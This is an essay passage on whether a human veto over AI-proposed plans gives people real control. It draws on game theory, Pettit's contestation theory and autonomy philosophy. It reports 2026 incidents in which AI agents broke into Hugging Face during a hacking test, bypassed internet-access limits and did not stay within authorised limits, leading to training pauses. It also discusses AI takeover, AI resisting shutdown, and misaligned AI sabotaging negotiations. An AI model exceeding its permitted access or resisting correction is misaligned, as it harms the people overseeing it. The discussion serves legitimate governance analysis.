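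Suppose two firms each earn 3 a year if both let people veto harmful plans, and 1 if neither does. If only one does, it earns nothing and its rival earns 4. In a single year, each firm earns more without the veto, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. GideonF treats it as a game that the owners play once, but most firms meet their competitors again. If one firm drops its veto and its rival responds by permanently dropping its own, the first firm gains 1 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Both firms then do better by keeping the veto if, each year, the chance that they will compete again the next year is more than one in three.

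That result assumes each firm can see what the other is doing, and that a year's head start isn't decisive. Neither is certain with AI. A veto that exists only on paper looks much like a real one from outside, and a firm that gets ahead for a year may stay ahead. GideonF adds that AI systems will probably do the negotiating, with attitudes to risk and bargaining that their developers may have fixed early on. He also thinks people with a stake in the status quo, or misaligned AI systems, might sabotage the talks.

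A law can make competing firms keep a human veto when a private agreement can't, because the state can inspect firms and punish the ones that cheat. If a law requires human approval and both firms therefore grow at 18 per cent, each keeps half of the total. The EU's rules on human oversight bind every company that sells a high-risk system there, although the EU has already postponed them. Such a law also solves the problem of harm to outsiders, because it applies even when a firm has no reason of its own to refuse.

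But countries compete too, and a country that requires human approval may fall behind one that doesn't. Carl Shulman, who joined the argument between Critch and Christiano, thought this was manageable. He argued that only a handful of powers matter, and that they are rich enough to be cautious and still stay ahead of smaller countries. He compared the task to avoiding nuclear war, in which leaders have their own lives at stake. Critch was less confident, and estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century.

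Shulman's comparison works for a danger that every leader can see. Leaders have much less reason to act when a veto slowly falls out of use, because no single year is an emergency and the country that acts first is immediately at a disadvantage.

### What AI developers did in 2026

AI companies have already had to decide whether to stop while their rivals carry on. People still run these companies and can propose actions as well as refuse them, so their choices provide little evidence about a bare veto. They do show whether an organisation under heavy competition will stop its own systems when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

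The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's promise to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is close to what we would expect from Futerman's argument. Anthropic can still stop whenever it likes, but its decision now depends partly on how close its rivals are.

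OpenAI, however, paused training several times that year. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September an agent bypassed a limit on its internet access. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools.

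OpenAI also gave up the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its competitors kept going, with Anthropic launching a new model on 22 September and Google announcing one on 30 September.

OpenAI therefore accepted real losses with rivals close behind it, which counts against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. Anthropic did too. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, about six months after dropping its promise. So far, Anthropic's written commitment has been a poor guide to what it did.

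The August pauses probably did little competitive harm because they were short. If a developer's systems double in ability every four months, a two-week pause leaves it about 8 per cent behind, and the gap doesn't widen once work resumes. The pauses didn't deter investors either. At the end of September, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Continuing would also have been risky for OpenAI, because it had just caused a very public break-in, and by the time of the September pause a US senator had opened an investigation.

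The companies seem to think that a longer slowdown would have to be joint. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. As ANI reported, Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. Neither made a similar promise to slow down alone. Hosting evaluators is a fairly small burden, whereas a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by a rival. It is unclear whether any developer would keep up a long pause while a competitor pulled clearly ahead, and Anthropic's revised policy no longer commits it to do so.

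## Does being able to contest decisions amount to controlling them?

If a human veto survived competition, people could challenge decisions they had no part in making. The political philosopher Philip Pettit has argued since the 1990s that this kind of power is an essential part of democracy. His theory therefore looks like the natural defence of a veto-only arrangement.

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined freedom as non-domination, an idea he traces to the Roman republic. A person is free in this sense if nobody has unchecked power to interfere in their choices. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all his life, but he isn't free, because the master could change his mind at any time.

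Governments interfere with people by taxing and punishing them. Pettit thinks they can do this without dominating anyone if citizens share equally in control of the government. His test is whether people who lose from a decision can reasonably blame bad luck. Someone who gets a new prison next door can do so if the authorities had to weigh her interests like everyone else's, but not if they were free to ignore her.

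### Authors and editors

Pettit (2002) argues in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* that democracy should make governments follow public reasons, the considerations that people on all sides accept as relevant to public decisions. The hardship a road would cause rural people is a public reason, but the profit it would bring one contractor is not. A government can overlook a policy that public reasons support, which Pettit calls a false negative, or adopt one that serves only a faction, which he calls a false positive.

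Elections help prevent false negatives, because candidates compete to find policies that voters will support. Contestation, which means challenging decisions before someone who can change them, helps prevent false positives. Pettit compares the two powers to writing and editing a newspaper. The people as a whole write the laws through their elected representatives, and individuals and groups edit those laws.

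Pettit thinks citizens who can challenge their government have the same forms of control over it that an editor has over articles. An editor can reject an article or demand changes. Writers also censor themselves because they know what she will object to. Even an article she prints untouched is partly her responsibility, since she could have stopped it.

Pettit's distinction implies that editorial control isn't enough by itself. An editor can't reject an article that nobody has written, and citizens with only editorial control can't make a government propose a badly needed reform. Pettit argued that elections aren't enough for democracy, but he didn't claim that contestation alone is enough.

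Two of his examples might suggest otherwise, but in both the people helped to choose the proposer, which they couldn't do if the proposer were permanent. The seventeenth-century writer James Harrington wanted a small senate to propose laws and a popular assembly to accept or reject them, but citizens would have elected a third of the senate every year. In Rome, the consuls governed and the tribunes could veto, but Romans elected their consuls every year.

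Pettit also thinks that public opinion can push a government to propose something new. He cites the historian Oliver MacDonagh, who studied how Victorian Britain improved conditions in factories and on emigrant ships. Newspapers publicised an abuse, people were outraged, and the government responded because it feared seeming indifferent. MacDonagh thought this fear mattered more than the election of reforming politicians. Protest can therefore partly substitute for the power to propose, but only if the proposer has a reason to care what people think. An AI system that didn't need their votes, taxes or labour would have much less reason to care.

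Anyone defending a veto-only arrangement can cite Pettit to argue that the power to challenge decisions is a real share of control over them, but not that this share is sufficient.

### What contestation requires

People need known grounds for challenging a decision. In Pettit's account, this means a society must have a stock of public reasons, and the government must disclose what it is doing and which of those reasons justify it. People also need channels they can use, such as courts, tribunals and ombudsmen, or less formal ones such as newspapers, demonstrations and campaign groups. Finally, they need an impartial forum to hear the challenge. Pettit cites research by Tom Tyler and others which found that people tend to accept a ruling if they think the process was fair, even when they dislike the result.

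The European Union gives national parliaments grounds and a channel for contesting proposed laws but no impartial forum, because the European Commission judges objections to its own proposals. Parliaments have eight weeks to object that a proposal deals with something better left to the member states. If the objections represent at least a third of the parliaments' votes, the Commission has to review the proposal, but it may then keep it unchanged. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, describes the first time objections reached this threshold, in 2012, when twelve parliaments objected to a proposed regulation on the right to collective action. The Commission withdrew the proposal, but said this was because it lacked support among governments.

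Contestation differs from a veto. An editor can ask for changes, which someone with only a veto can't do. But a citizen who contests a decision gets only a hearing, and the decision stands if she loses. Schulman's leash gives the human approver more power than that, because the AI can't act until she agrees. It gives no say to other people affected by the action, though. If an AI asks a manager for permission to fire a worker, the leash gives the worker no way to contest the decision.

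Contesting decisions by argument also requires a decision-maker whose decisions are consistent with one another, which is Pettit's main reason for opposing government by referendum. Suppose three voters each answer these questions consistently.

| Voter | Is a flood likely? | If a flood is likely, should the town build a wall? | Should the town build a wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No |
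| B | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other, even though each voter's answers are consistent. A party or a parliament can notice the contradiction and resolve it, but Pettit thinks an electorate is too large and too loosely organised to do so. If so, nobody could challenge the electorate's decisions by pointing to its reasons.

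This argument is a good reason to have a body that can reconcile decisions, but a much weaker reason to stop citizens from proposing them. When Swiss voters approved larger pensions but rejected a tax to help pay for them, they left their parliament to reconcile the two. The argument also doesn't favour human authors in particular. An AI system might well be more consistent than any parliament, which would make it easier to argue with, provided its stated reasons are its real ones.

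### Influence, direction and control

Nearly everyone agrees that democracy means popular control. But Pettit (2013) points out in *L'énigme démocratique* that popular control, as many people understand it, doesn't make a government legitimate. To solve this problem, he distinguishes three meanings of "control".

The weakest form of influence is causal influence, which means only making some difference to what happens. An essay on Pettit published by IEET, a technology think tank, gives the example of a man who stands in the road and waves his arms. He will affect the traffic, but he can't decide where it goes.

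Intentional direction is much stronger. A police officer in the same place directs the traffic, because drivers recognise her signals and she knows where she wants them to go. A whole people would need a single will to direct its government like this. Pettit considers this idea obscure, and dangerous because it invites a majority to speak for everybody.

The control Pettit (2004) defends in *Depoliticizing Democracy* lies between these. The people influence the government, and their influence reliably pushes it towards decisions that respect public reasons, even if nobody intends the overall result. In the Victorian reforms, for example, people who were angry about one abuse after another brought about a new system of inspection without having to plan it. In a footnote, he adds that people can have control without actively doing anything, as long as the government would have acted differently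 if their views had been different.

A bare veto can pass this test and still do very little for its holder. In the original bargaining example, where a refusal leaves policy at 20, a veto holder who wants 40 gets an offer of 60. If she wanted 30, the offer would be 40, and if she wanted 50, it would be 80. The outcome moves two points for every one-point change in what she wants, so it depends heavily on her views. Yet in all three cases she ends up no better off than if she had refused.

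Pettit can answer that control also requires the outcome to move towards what public reasons support. That seems right, but it counts against treating a bare veto as control. The proposer in the example studies the veto holder's views only to find out how much she will put up with. The veto holder influences the outcome without directing it, even in Pettit's modest sense.

### Does dispersing power weaken control?

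Pettit wants to divide power among voters, legislators, courts and independent agencies so that each can check the others. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit 2024) discusses the objections that dividing power this way destroys sovereignty, weakens the people's control and creates too many veto points.

The objection about sovereignty goes back to Jean Bodin, who argued in 1576 that laws are commands and need a single commander, or they may contradict each other. Thomas Hobbes later compared a state with divided powers to a man with another man growing out of his side. Pettit agrees that a state needs a final authority, but thinks the whole system can be that authority if its rules keep the laws coherent. He compares looking for the sovereign among the system's parts to seeing all the Oxford colleges and then asking to see the university, an example he takes from the philosopher Gilbert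 Ryle.

This is a convincing reply to Bodin, but it leaves open how much power each part should have. An AI that wrote every law and an electorate that could only refuse them would also form one sovereign system, in which the people could still have very little say.

Pettit replies that unelected bodies weaken popular control only if democracy means carrying out a collective will. If it means following public reasons, politicians are sometimes the wrong people to decide. They would, for instance, draw electoral boundaries to suit themselves. Pettit's other example is the 1988 US presidential campaign, when George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a terrible crime committed by a prisoner on leave from a Massachusetts prison. After that, politicians were afraid to look soft on crime, whatever the evidence about sentencing. Pettit would therefore give such decisions to expert commissions and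 leave parliament only ultimate control.

The remaining objection is that dispersed power causes gridlock by giving too many people a chance to block decisions. Pettit's account of contestation at least partly answers this, because a challenger gets a hearing rather than a veto. He also wants constitutional limits and early consultation to prevent many disputes. But hearings take time, and someone who sues to stop a housing scheme may delay it for years even if she loses.

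George Tsebelis's work on veto players helps show when extra checks cause gridlock. If one veto holder wants policy at 40 and another wants it at 60, any policy between those points is stuck, as it was under the filibuster. Adding a court that wants 50 and can also block changes makes no difference, but adding one that wants 80 extends the stuck range to 80. So the number of veto points matters less than how far apart their holders' preferences are. Humans and a badly misaligned AI might be very far apart, in which case the veto that protects the humans would also cause gridlock.

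### Courts, commissions and citizens

In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), John McCormick objects that Pettit leaves contestation mostly to judges and other elites, so that ordinary people remain passive. McCormick thinks Rome's poorer citizens were better protected because they had magistrates of their own. He therefore proposes a People's Tribunate for the United States. A lottery that excludes the wealthy and people who have held major office would choose 51 citizens for a single one-year term. Each year, a majority of them could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. The tribunes could also call one national referendum on any subject and start impeachment proceedings against officials.

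This design avoids some weaknesses of the Roman office. In Rome a senator could block a popular law with the help of one willing tribune out of ten, but McCormick's tribunate needs 26 votes to veto anything. The limit of one veto for each branch of government should also make the tribunes choose carefully. However, if they vetoed a popular law, the people would have to wait for the next lottery to replace them, whereas the Romans removed Octavius from office for doing this.

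McCormick also gives his tribunes the referendum, which lets them put new questions to a popular vote. He evidently doesn't think a veto alone would make the people active. A tribunate that could only strike down three decisions a year could block at most three false positives and couldn't correct any false negatives.

Pettit gives ordinary people a larger role than McCormick's criticism suggests. He praises a restless public that writes to newspapers, demonstrates and sometimes breaks the law in protest, and thinks campaign groups may do more than elected representatives to contest decisions. But this kind of contestation depends on people and organisations that a constitution cannot create. Roussin (2013), in *Démocratie contestataire ou contestation de la démocratie*, gives the example of the American press, which had the legal right to challenge the government's case for the 2003 Iraq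 war but mostly stayed silent before the war.

Roussin mainly criticizes the expert bodies. She argues that when unelected institutions have a near monopoly on contestation, they can end up contesting democracy instead of improving it. She also thinks it is a mistake to treat political conflict like a scientific dispute that better information can settle. A protest is often about who has power, and an expert panel can't resolve that by finding the correct answer. In *Guarding Against Imperium*, Dzoba similarly argues that Pettit's institutions overlook the gap in power between legislators and ordinary citizens.

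Pettit answers that parliament can always overrule or abolish a commission, and that the commission has to justify its decisions in public. This is a fair answer for a commission that sets sentencing guidelines, since any politician or journalist can check whether crime has gone up. The answer is weaker when the commission produces most of the evidence about how well it is doing.

Cristina Lafont would object to both McCormick's lottery and rule by experts. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that people who defer blindly to others, whether experts or a random sample of citizens, don't govern themselves, because they can't see the resulting laws as their own. She does support contestation, and defends judicial review because it lets a single citizen force everyone else to discuss whether a law violates her rights. For Lafont, then, a challenge is valuable mainly because it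 starts a public argument. A person who silently vetoes an AI's plan can block it without starting one.

### Does contestation need equals?

These critics assume that citizens could understand the government's reasons if they had the time and information. Rost argues that political theory has always relied on this assumption, which he calls "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways. In Pettit's theory, for example, citizens must be able to tell when a decision is arbitrary before they can contest it.

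Rost examines what would happen if the assumption failed. He imagines an AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and has a limited public task, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Humans can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and they must renew its mandate regularly. He also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job. He then applies six requirements from political theory and AI safety to this case.

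| Requirement | What goes wrong | Could better institutions fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can't follow its reasons | No, it needs new theory |
| Non-domination | Citizens can't effectively contest its decisions | No, it needs new theory |
| Limited scope | Its successes lead people to give it more tasks | Perhaps |
| Resilience | Too much depends on one system | Perhaps |
| Accountability | Overseers can't judge its performance | It depends on technical progress |
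| Accepting correction | Nobody knows how to guarantee it | It depends on technical progress |

Rost thinks legitimacy, non-domination and accountability would fail together, because all three depend on people being able to judge the system for themselves. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governor and eventually replace him. If nobody can judge how well an AI is doing, explanations, questions and sanctions all become useless.

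He considers the objection that he has rigged the result by applying democratic standards to something that by definition exceeds human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and sentencing software. The reply is weak because people can in principle understand all of those institutions, so the mixed results leave open whether the standards guarantee his verdict on one that people can't understand.

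Rost's claim that legitimacy and non-domination are beyond institutional design is also hard to reconcile with his own suggestions. At the end of the paper, he proposes having several AI systems check each other to address domination, and limiting AI to tasks whose results people can assess to address the problem of legitimacy. Both are matters of institutional design. Rost would probably say that these measures reduce the problems without solving them, but the same is true of most constitutional safeguards.

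People can also contest decisions whose reasoning they can't follow. A patient can sue a surgeon without knowing any surgery, because other surgeons can testify, and a child can challenge a decision through a lawyer. Rost could answer that some human understands the matter in these cases. Pettit's theory doesn't obviously cover these cases, since *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* discusses a state's power over its adult, able-minded members.

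With a superintelligent system, the expert witness would have to be another AI. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, an AI critic helped a weaker judge in three of five pairings, so the idea isn't hopeless. But those judges assessed programs and puzzles, and the gap Rost has in mind between judge and AI is much wider. It is therefore plausible that existing institutions wouldn't be enough, as Rost claims, but his further claim that no new design could be enough is unproven.

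The argument about domination has a further gap, because intelligence isn't the same as power. A chess program can beat everyone without dominating anyone. Rost's AI dominates people because it could get round the limits they set, and whether it could do so depends on the problem of correction, which he says technical progress might solve. If engineers could make it impossible for the system to resist a shutdown, people would still need to know when to order one, but the system would no longer dominate them in the way Rost describes.

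It would matter how the engineers did this. Rost suggests that a very capable AI might decide for itself to accept correction, because it sees the value of keeping people's trust. By Pettit's standard that would not make people free, because they would be relying on the system's continued goodwill, like the slave with the kind master.

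## Does the power to refuse secure self-determination?

The slave with the kind master can't refuse an order. People under a veto-only arrangement could refuse every proposal, so someone might defend the arrangement by arguing that they run their own lives. The argument would go like this:

1. If people can refuse a decision and let it take effect, nobody has imposed it on them.
2. A decision that nobody has imposed on people is their own.
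3. People who live only under decisions of their own determine their own lives.

People who can refuse every decision may still be unable to determine their own lives. The power to refuse seems sufficient in the case of a marriage proposal, but someone who receives one can usually also propose, or stay single without suffering much. A veto holder may be unable to propose an alternative or to refuse without suffering much.

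### When refusing is unbearable

A decision can be imposed even on someone who accepts it, depending on what would have happened if they had refused. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl give the example of a person who must either become an engineer or be shot in the head. She can formally refuse to be an engineer, but she has hardly any say over her career. They think a person needs several options that she considers at least decent and that differ in ways she cares about.

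The philosopher Joseph Raz described a similar problem in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her constantly. She needs all her strength and ingenuity to stay alive and never has a chance to think about anything else. She makes important decisions all day, but nearly every wrong one would kill her. A people that depended on an AI system for water and medicine might be in a milder version of her position whenever the system asked for approval, even if it never threatened anyone.

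The hunted woman doesn't determine her own life. One could reply that nobody has imposed anything on her, since only a person can impose something, but that saves only the claim about imposition.

A veto also covers only changes. Someone born into poverty can refuse every proposal and remain in a poverty they never agreed to. When a group holds the veto, the majority can still impose a decision on the voters who opposed it. A group may even be unable to refuse when all its members want to. Lovett and Zuehl mention the labourers who built the pyramids, who couldn't organise a refusal because the authorities would have executed anyone who tried. So the claim that nothing is imposed on those who can refuse is strongest for a single person who can tolerate the result of refusing.

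### The diner who never sees a menu

Suppose a diner eats every evening at a restaurant without a menu. The kitchen brings him one dish at a time, and he can send back as many as he likes for free. If he refuses everything, he can go home and eat bread and cheese, so nobody is forcing anything on him.

A diner can refuse any dish a kitchen serves him, but he can't order one. The kitchen can cook 50 dishes. He would eat any of 20 of them rather than go home, and he would like the fish stew best. The kitchen can serve him whichever of the 20 is cheapest to make. He doesn't know that the stew exists, and if he sends back a plate of lentils, the kitchen can bring him more lentils. He could eat there fairly happily for years without ever deciding what to have for dinner.

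The diner has consented to the lentils, but he isn't the author of the choice. In Lovett and Zuehl's account, a person is the author of something only if her own intentions bring it about, and her approval isn't enough. The diner's intentions explain why he eats the lentils instead of going home, but not why the kitchen cooked lentils. His consent still matters a great deal, since without it the kitchen would be force-feeding him.

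A better kitchen might know his tastes perfectly and always bring what he would have ordered. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall uses an idea from the economist Amartya Sen to consider someone in this position, who gets something because they would choose it if they had the choice, but has no control over whether they get it. Wall suggests that a life can lack something if the person living it can't shape it, even if they find it satisfying. The diner may have less reason to find out what else he likes, and he depends on the kitchen continuing to care, though some people will think he has nothing to complain about if he always gets his stew.

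A more serious objection is that nobody writes all their own options. Most diners order from a menu that somebody else wrote, and Raz said only that an autonomous person is *part* author of their life. But diners can compare the dishes, try another restaurant or cook for themselves, while someone who faces a single permanent proposer can do none of these things.

### Having enough to choose from

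Raz's other example is a man who has fallen into a pit and can't climb out or call for help. He has enough food to live without much suffering, and he can choose whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear. Wall asks us to assume that nobody pushed or tricked him. Nobody has then imposed anything on him, and his few decisions are his own, yet he plainly doesn't determine how his life goes.

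Raz concluded that autonomy requires an adequate range of options, appropriate mental abilities, and independence, according to *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000).

A veto over each of ten unrelated proposals lets its holder bring about any of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. But a large number of options isn't enough, as Lovett and Zuehl point out with the case of 500 almost identical breakfast cereals. If all ten proposals are trivial, the veto holder is not much better off than the man in the pit. A generous proposer could offer plenty of important and varied choices, and the veto holder would then have an adequate range for as long as the generosity lasted. Raz also requires independence, which excludes coercion and manipulation, and a proposer that selects every option is very well placed to manipulate.

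The original argument seems convincing because "their own" changes meaning partway through. If it means "not against their will", people can have decisions of their own and still have no control over their lives, like the man in the pit. If it means "of their own making", a decision doesn't become theirs just because nobody imposed it on them.

People might freely choose a veto-only arrangement. Wall discusses John Stuart Mill's example of women who, Mill assumed, had freely entered polygamous marriages that left them with little freedom. One could call their lives autonomous because they chose them, or hold that an autonomous person has to keep making her own decisions. Wall takes the second view because the first ignores the loss of future choices. A people that voted once for a permanent veto-only arrangement would suffer the same loss. The US House of Representatives avoids it when it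 gives up the power to amend, because it does so for one bill at a time.

### Can a people that only ratifies govern itself?

Lovett and Zuehl imagine that a reliable deity gives a society an algorithm that turns facts about the society into perfectly just laws, and that the society could replace its legislature with it. Everyone would then be equally powerless, so nobody would have political power over anyone else, and the algorithm arguably couldn't coerce people because it isn't an agent. Lovett and Zuehl accept that a society as unjust as ours would have strong reasons to switch, but they think it would still lose something valuable, namely joint authorship, in which laws express intentions that citizens share.

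Lovett and Zuehl's standard example of a shared intention is a couple painting a house blue. Both want to paint it together, their plans fit together, and each will do their part only if they expect the other to help. Voters can meet the same conditions on a much larger scale. One voter in millions controls nothing, but a single player in a marching band doesn't control the music either, and Lovett and Zuehl think each player can still be a joint author of it.

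If the people can veto the algorithm's laws, they regain more self-determination than one might expect. Voters who want a proposed law and turn out together to pass it seem to meet the conditions for a shared intention, and Lovett and Zuehl accept that referendums can express such intentions. Voters can also be authors of what they keep. If they refuse every plan to sell the public hospitals, the hospitals stay public because the voters meant them to. Lovett and Zuehl similarly hold that people who lose the argument over the budget of Britain's National Health Service can still be joint authors of its existence.

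A people that can only ratify proposals can't start with an aim and then get it into law. Lovett and Zuehl imagine American voters who had already decided by 1932 that they wanted social security, and who elected Franklin Roosevelt to bring it about. A people that only ratifies would have had to wait for the proposer to think of it. Lovett and Zuehl also consider a small community ruled by elders whom it could easily remove. Its members are authors of the fact that the elders rule, but not of the elders' decisions unless they also determine policy. A ratifying people has more influence over each decision than this community does, but it can't replace the proposer. It governs itself in part, mostly by accepting or rejecting what is proposed.

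Reiter's *The Authorship Principle* sets a stricter standard, defining democracy as people's shared capacity to take part in making the laws they live under. Reiter argues that even elected representatives separate citizens from this power. A people that can only accept or reject proposed laws fails this test, but so do nearly all existing democracies. The test therefore can't explain why losing an elected legislature would matter.

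Stilz's *Decolonization and Self-Determination* compares three explanations of why colonial powers had to leave: they governed unjustly, they denied people democratic representation, or their subjects couldn't affirm the institutions imposed on them. Stilz prefers the last because it best reflects people's interest as "makers" in taking part in shared projects they value.

If colonists could refuse any decree from the imperial capital but could not issue their own, and the decrees were just, the first explanation would give them no reason to seek independence. Yet many would surely still want it, because they would want to build something themselves rather than only approve what others had built.

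David Miller warns, however, that theories like Stilz's can collapse into voluntarism if what matters is whether people subjectively affirm the regime. The inhabitants might come to affirm their veto-only arrangement, much as the diner is content with his lentils. If affirmation were enough for self-determination, a proposer could make the inhabitants self-determining just by making them content with the arrangement.

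### Choices that AI has already shaped

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, applies a similar concern to individuals. Ji borrows the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, for facing a major and largely irreversible decision and taking it up as one's own. People who drift instead get into a new life through small steps without recognising what they are committing to. Ji thinks AI can make people drift while they appear to everyone, including themselves, to be opting.

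The power to refuse may not secure self-determination, because important choices can be made before a person sees any options. An institution may use a system that turns need into a predicted cost, or merit into a score, and then offer people options based on those numbers. People can accept or decline, but the system's categories have already determined which options count as realistic. Appeals often come too late as well. A rejected applicant may learn what to change to get a different result, but have no chance to question whether the decision was based on the right goal.

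Ji therefore argues that someone subject to such a decision needs room to understand, question and reshape it. Ji recommends recording the assumptions behind a recommendation, showing people the alternatives before they commit, and giving them a second chance if the recommended path fails. A veto-only arrangement could include all of these sensible protections. But reshaping a decision means changing the options on offer, which requires directive power.

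The argument is philosophical, and Ji doesn't measure how often AI has this effect. Ji accepts that families, schools and markets also shape what people want, but claims that AI does it faster and makes one future look more settled than it is. That is plausible, but a person with no human adviser might see more possibilities with an AI's help.

### Power over and power to

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *power over* from *power to*, which helps explain what a veto gives people. One party has power over another, roughly, if it can get them to do things they wouldn't otherwise do. Power to is the capacity to do a broad range of things. When somebody gains illegitimate power over you, you necessarily lose by it, but somebody can gain power to without anyone else losing. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and able to do much more,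 and the patients may also become able to do much more.

A veto mainly limits the power others have over its holder. If an AI system can't give people orders without their agreement, it has to offer them something they prefer to refusing. The veto adds little to what people can do themselves, because it only lets them keep what exists. But if AI systems make people healthier and richer, people could have far more control over their private lives than anyone has today, even while holding only a veto over public decisions.

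Bales distinguishes "incapacitation", in which people lose the capacity to build good lives for themselves, from "disenfranchisement", in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation. A veto-only arrangement could avoid incapacitation and still involve considerable disenfranchisement, since humans could stop some changes but never choose a direction.

A veto may also fail to protect people from others' actions. Bales quotes the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who observed that anyone who plants trees or poisons water changes the conditions in which others live. A factory owner can poison a river without ordering the people downstream to do anything. Similarly, AI systems that bought up land and electricity could make refusal much worse for people without proposing anything to them. A veto protects people from this only if it covers the systems' actions as well as their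 proposals.

Bales writes about AI systems that seize power and don't care about human welfare, though he doubts that they will seek power insatiably. His distinctions apply equally to power that people hand over willingly.

### What a veto is good for

Medicine shows that a power well short of self-determination can matter a great deal. An adult patient may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. But she can't write her own prescription, and in 2005 the English Court of Appeal held in *Burke v General Medical Council* that patients can't require a doctor to give a treatment the doctor considers unsuitable. Within the consulting room, then, a patient has something close to a bare veto, and few people would call it worthless. (She can also find another doctor, which makes her position much better than that of someone with a permanent proposer.)

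The veto protects her from the worst things a doctor might do, and the same protection could be valuable to a whole society. Suppose 99 out of 100 proposals would each benefit people by 1, and the last would harm them by 1,000. If everything passes, they lose 901. If they can recognise the disaster and refuse only that proposal, they gain 99, which is a good reason to keep even a rarely used veto.

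Bagg's *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power* similarly defends democratic institutions as the least dangerous ones available, because a particular group is less likely to capture them for its own benefit. If Bagg is right that democracy needs no further justification from collective self-determination, a veto preserves part of democracy's value, but only part, because a permanent proposer has already captured the agenda.

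The patient's veto also means that her doctor has to explain the treatment and ask for her consent, which treats her as someone whose agreement matters even when her judgement is poor. This has value even when it doesn't lead to a better result, although a hurried request for a signature can remove most of that value.

Refusing can also give people time to think. If the proposer may come back next year, people who refuse today can still accept later, but they can't undo an irreversible change once they accept it. This makes a veto most useful for big decisions that people expect to learn more about.

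People can sometimes use a veto to win wider powers. Medieval English parliaments had the right to refuse taxes, and they used it to make kings answer their petitions. By the fifteenth century the Commons was introducing its own bills. This worked, as it did for the Roman tribunes who blocked elections, because the other side needed something. But an AI system that could pay for itself might need nothing from people except their permission.

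In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military use of AI research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that safeguards without any authority to refuse are merely symbolic. Researchers write ethics statements and impact assessments, but usually nobody has both the duty and the authority to stop a harmful use, so everyone can deny responsibility. Institutions that hold back on their own also lose money and influence to less careful rivals. Sahoo and colleagues therefore want committees that can block the transfer or deployment of research, though not the research itself, and compare them to the review boards that oversee medical experiments.

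They support the argument with a small mathematical model. When *n* people each have some responsibility, and *α* is the chance that any one of them coordinates with the rest, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*ⁿ⁻¹/*n*. With their default values of six people and a 95 per cent chance of coordination, this is about 13 per cent. They set the share with a veto to 100 per cent, so the model assumes their view without testing it. The claim is mostly convincing, since an adviser whom everyone may ignore can't protect anybody by being right. But "merely symbolic" is too strong, because a published warning can help a court or a newspaper stop something later.

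They also propose more than a veto, since they want the communities most at risk to be able to direct resources towards peaceful research as well as block military projects.

### The case against relying on it

The same veto can be worth a lot to one person and nothing to another. Suppose half of a town has piped water, and each half can refuse any plan for new pipes. The people with water can keep what they have, but the others can't get water by refusing plans. If the right to refuse were enough for self-determination, both halves would have it equally. In practice, a veto helps whoever benefits from the reversion point, which is the outcome if no proposal passes. John C. Calhoun, for example, wanted the slave states to have a veto over federal policy so that they could protect slavery.

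A veto can also block something very valuable. Suppose an AI system develops a treatment that would save 1,000 lives a month, and people who don't have the disease veto it for a year because they distrust the system. Their veto would lead to 12,000 deaths. It would also leave the patients with less power over their own lives, even though it would keep the AI from gaining power.

Sahoo and colleagues would limit such harm by allowing a veto only on stated grounds, such as a credible risk of military use, with a right of appeal. This is a reasonable safeguard against obstruction, but it weakens the veto against dangers that nobody foresaw when listing the grounds.

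Approval may also make a decision look more legitimate than it is. In December 1851 Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte dissolved the French parliament by force and arrested leading opponents. With much of the country under martial law, he then asked voters to approve or reject his new powers. About 92 per cent approved. He could present this as the will of the people, although voters had not chosen the question and rejecting him would not have brought their parliament back.

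Even a fair vote can mislead in this way, because approval shows only that people preferred the proposal to refusing it. In the bargaining example, the veto holder accepts a worse offer when refusing would hurt her more, but an outsider sees the same "yes" either way. The proposer can therefore cite her consent most easily when she has the least real choice.

Sahoo and colleagues use the term "ethics laundering" for treating a documented review as if it fulfilled an institution's responsibility. A veto that its holder can rarely risk using could serve the same purpose, and they warn that veto power itself might ease guilt while leaving existing power structures intact. Ji cites a similar criticism of projects that consult the people affected by AI but give them no authority.

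A veto holder could approve a proposal under protest and publish what she would have preferred, making it harder for the proposer to present her approval as full agreement. But she can name a better option only if she knows what else was possible.
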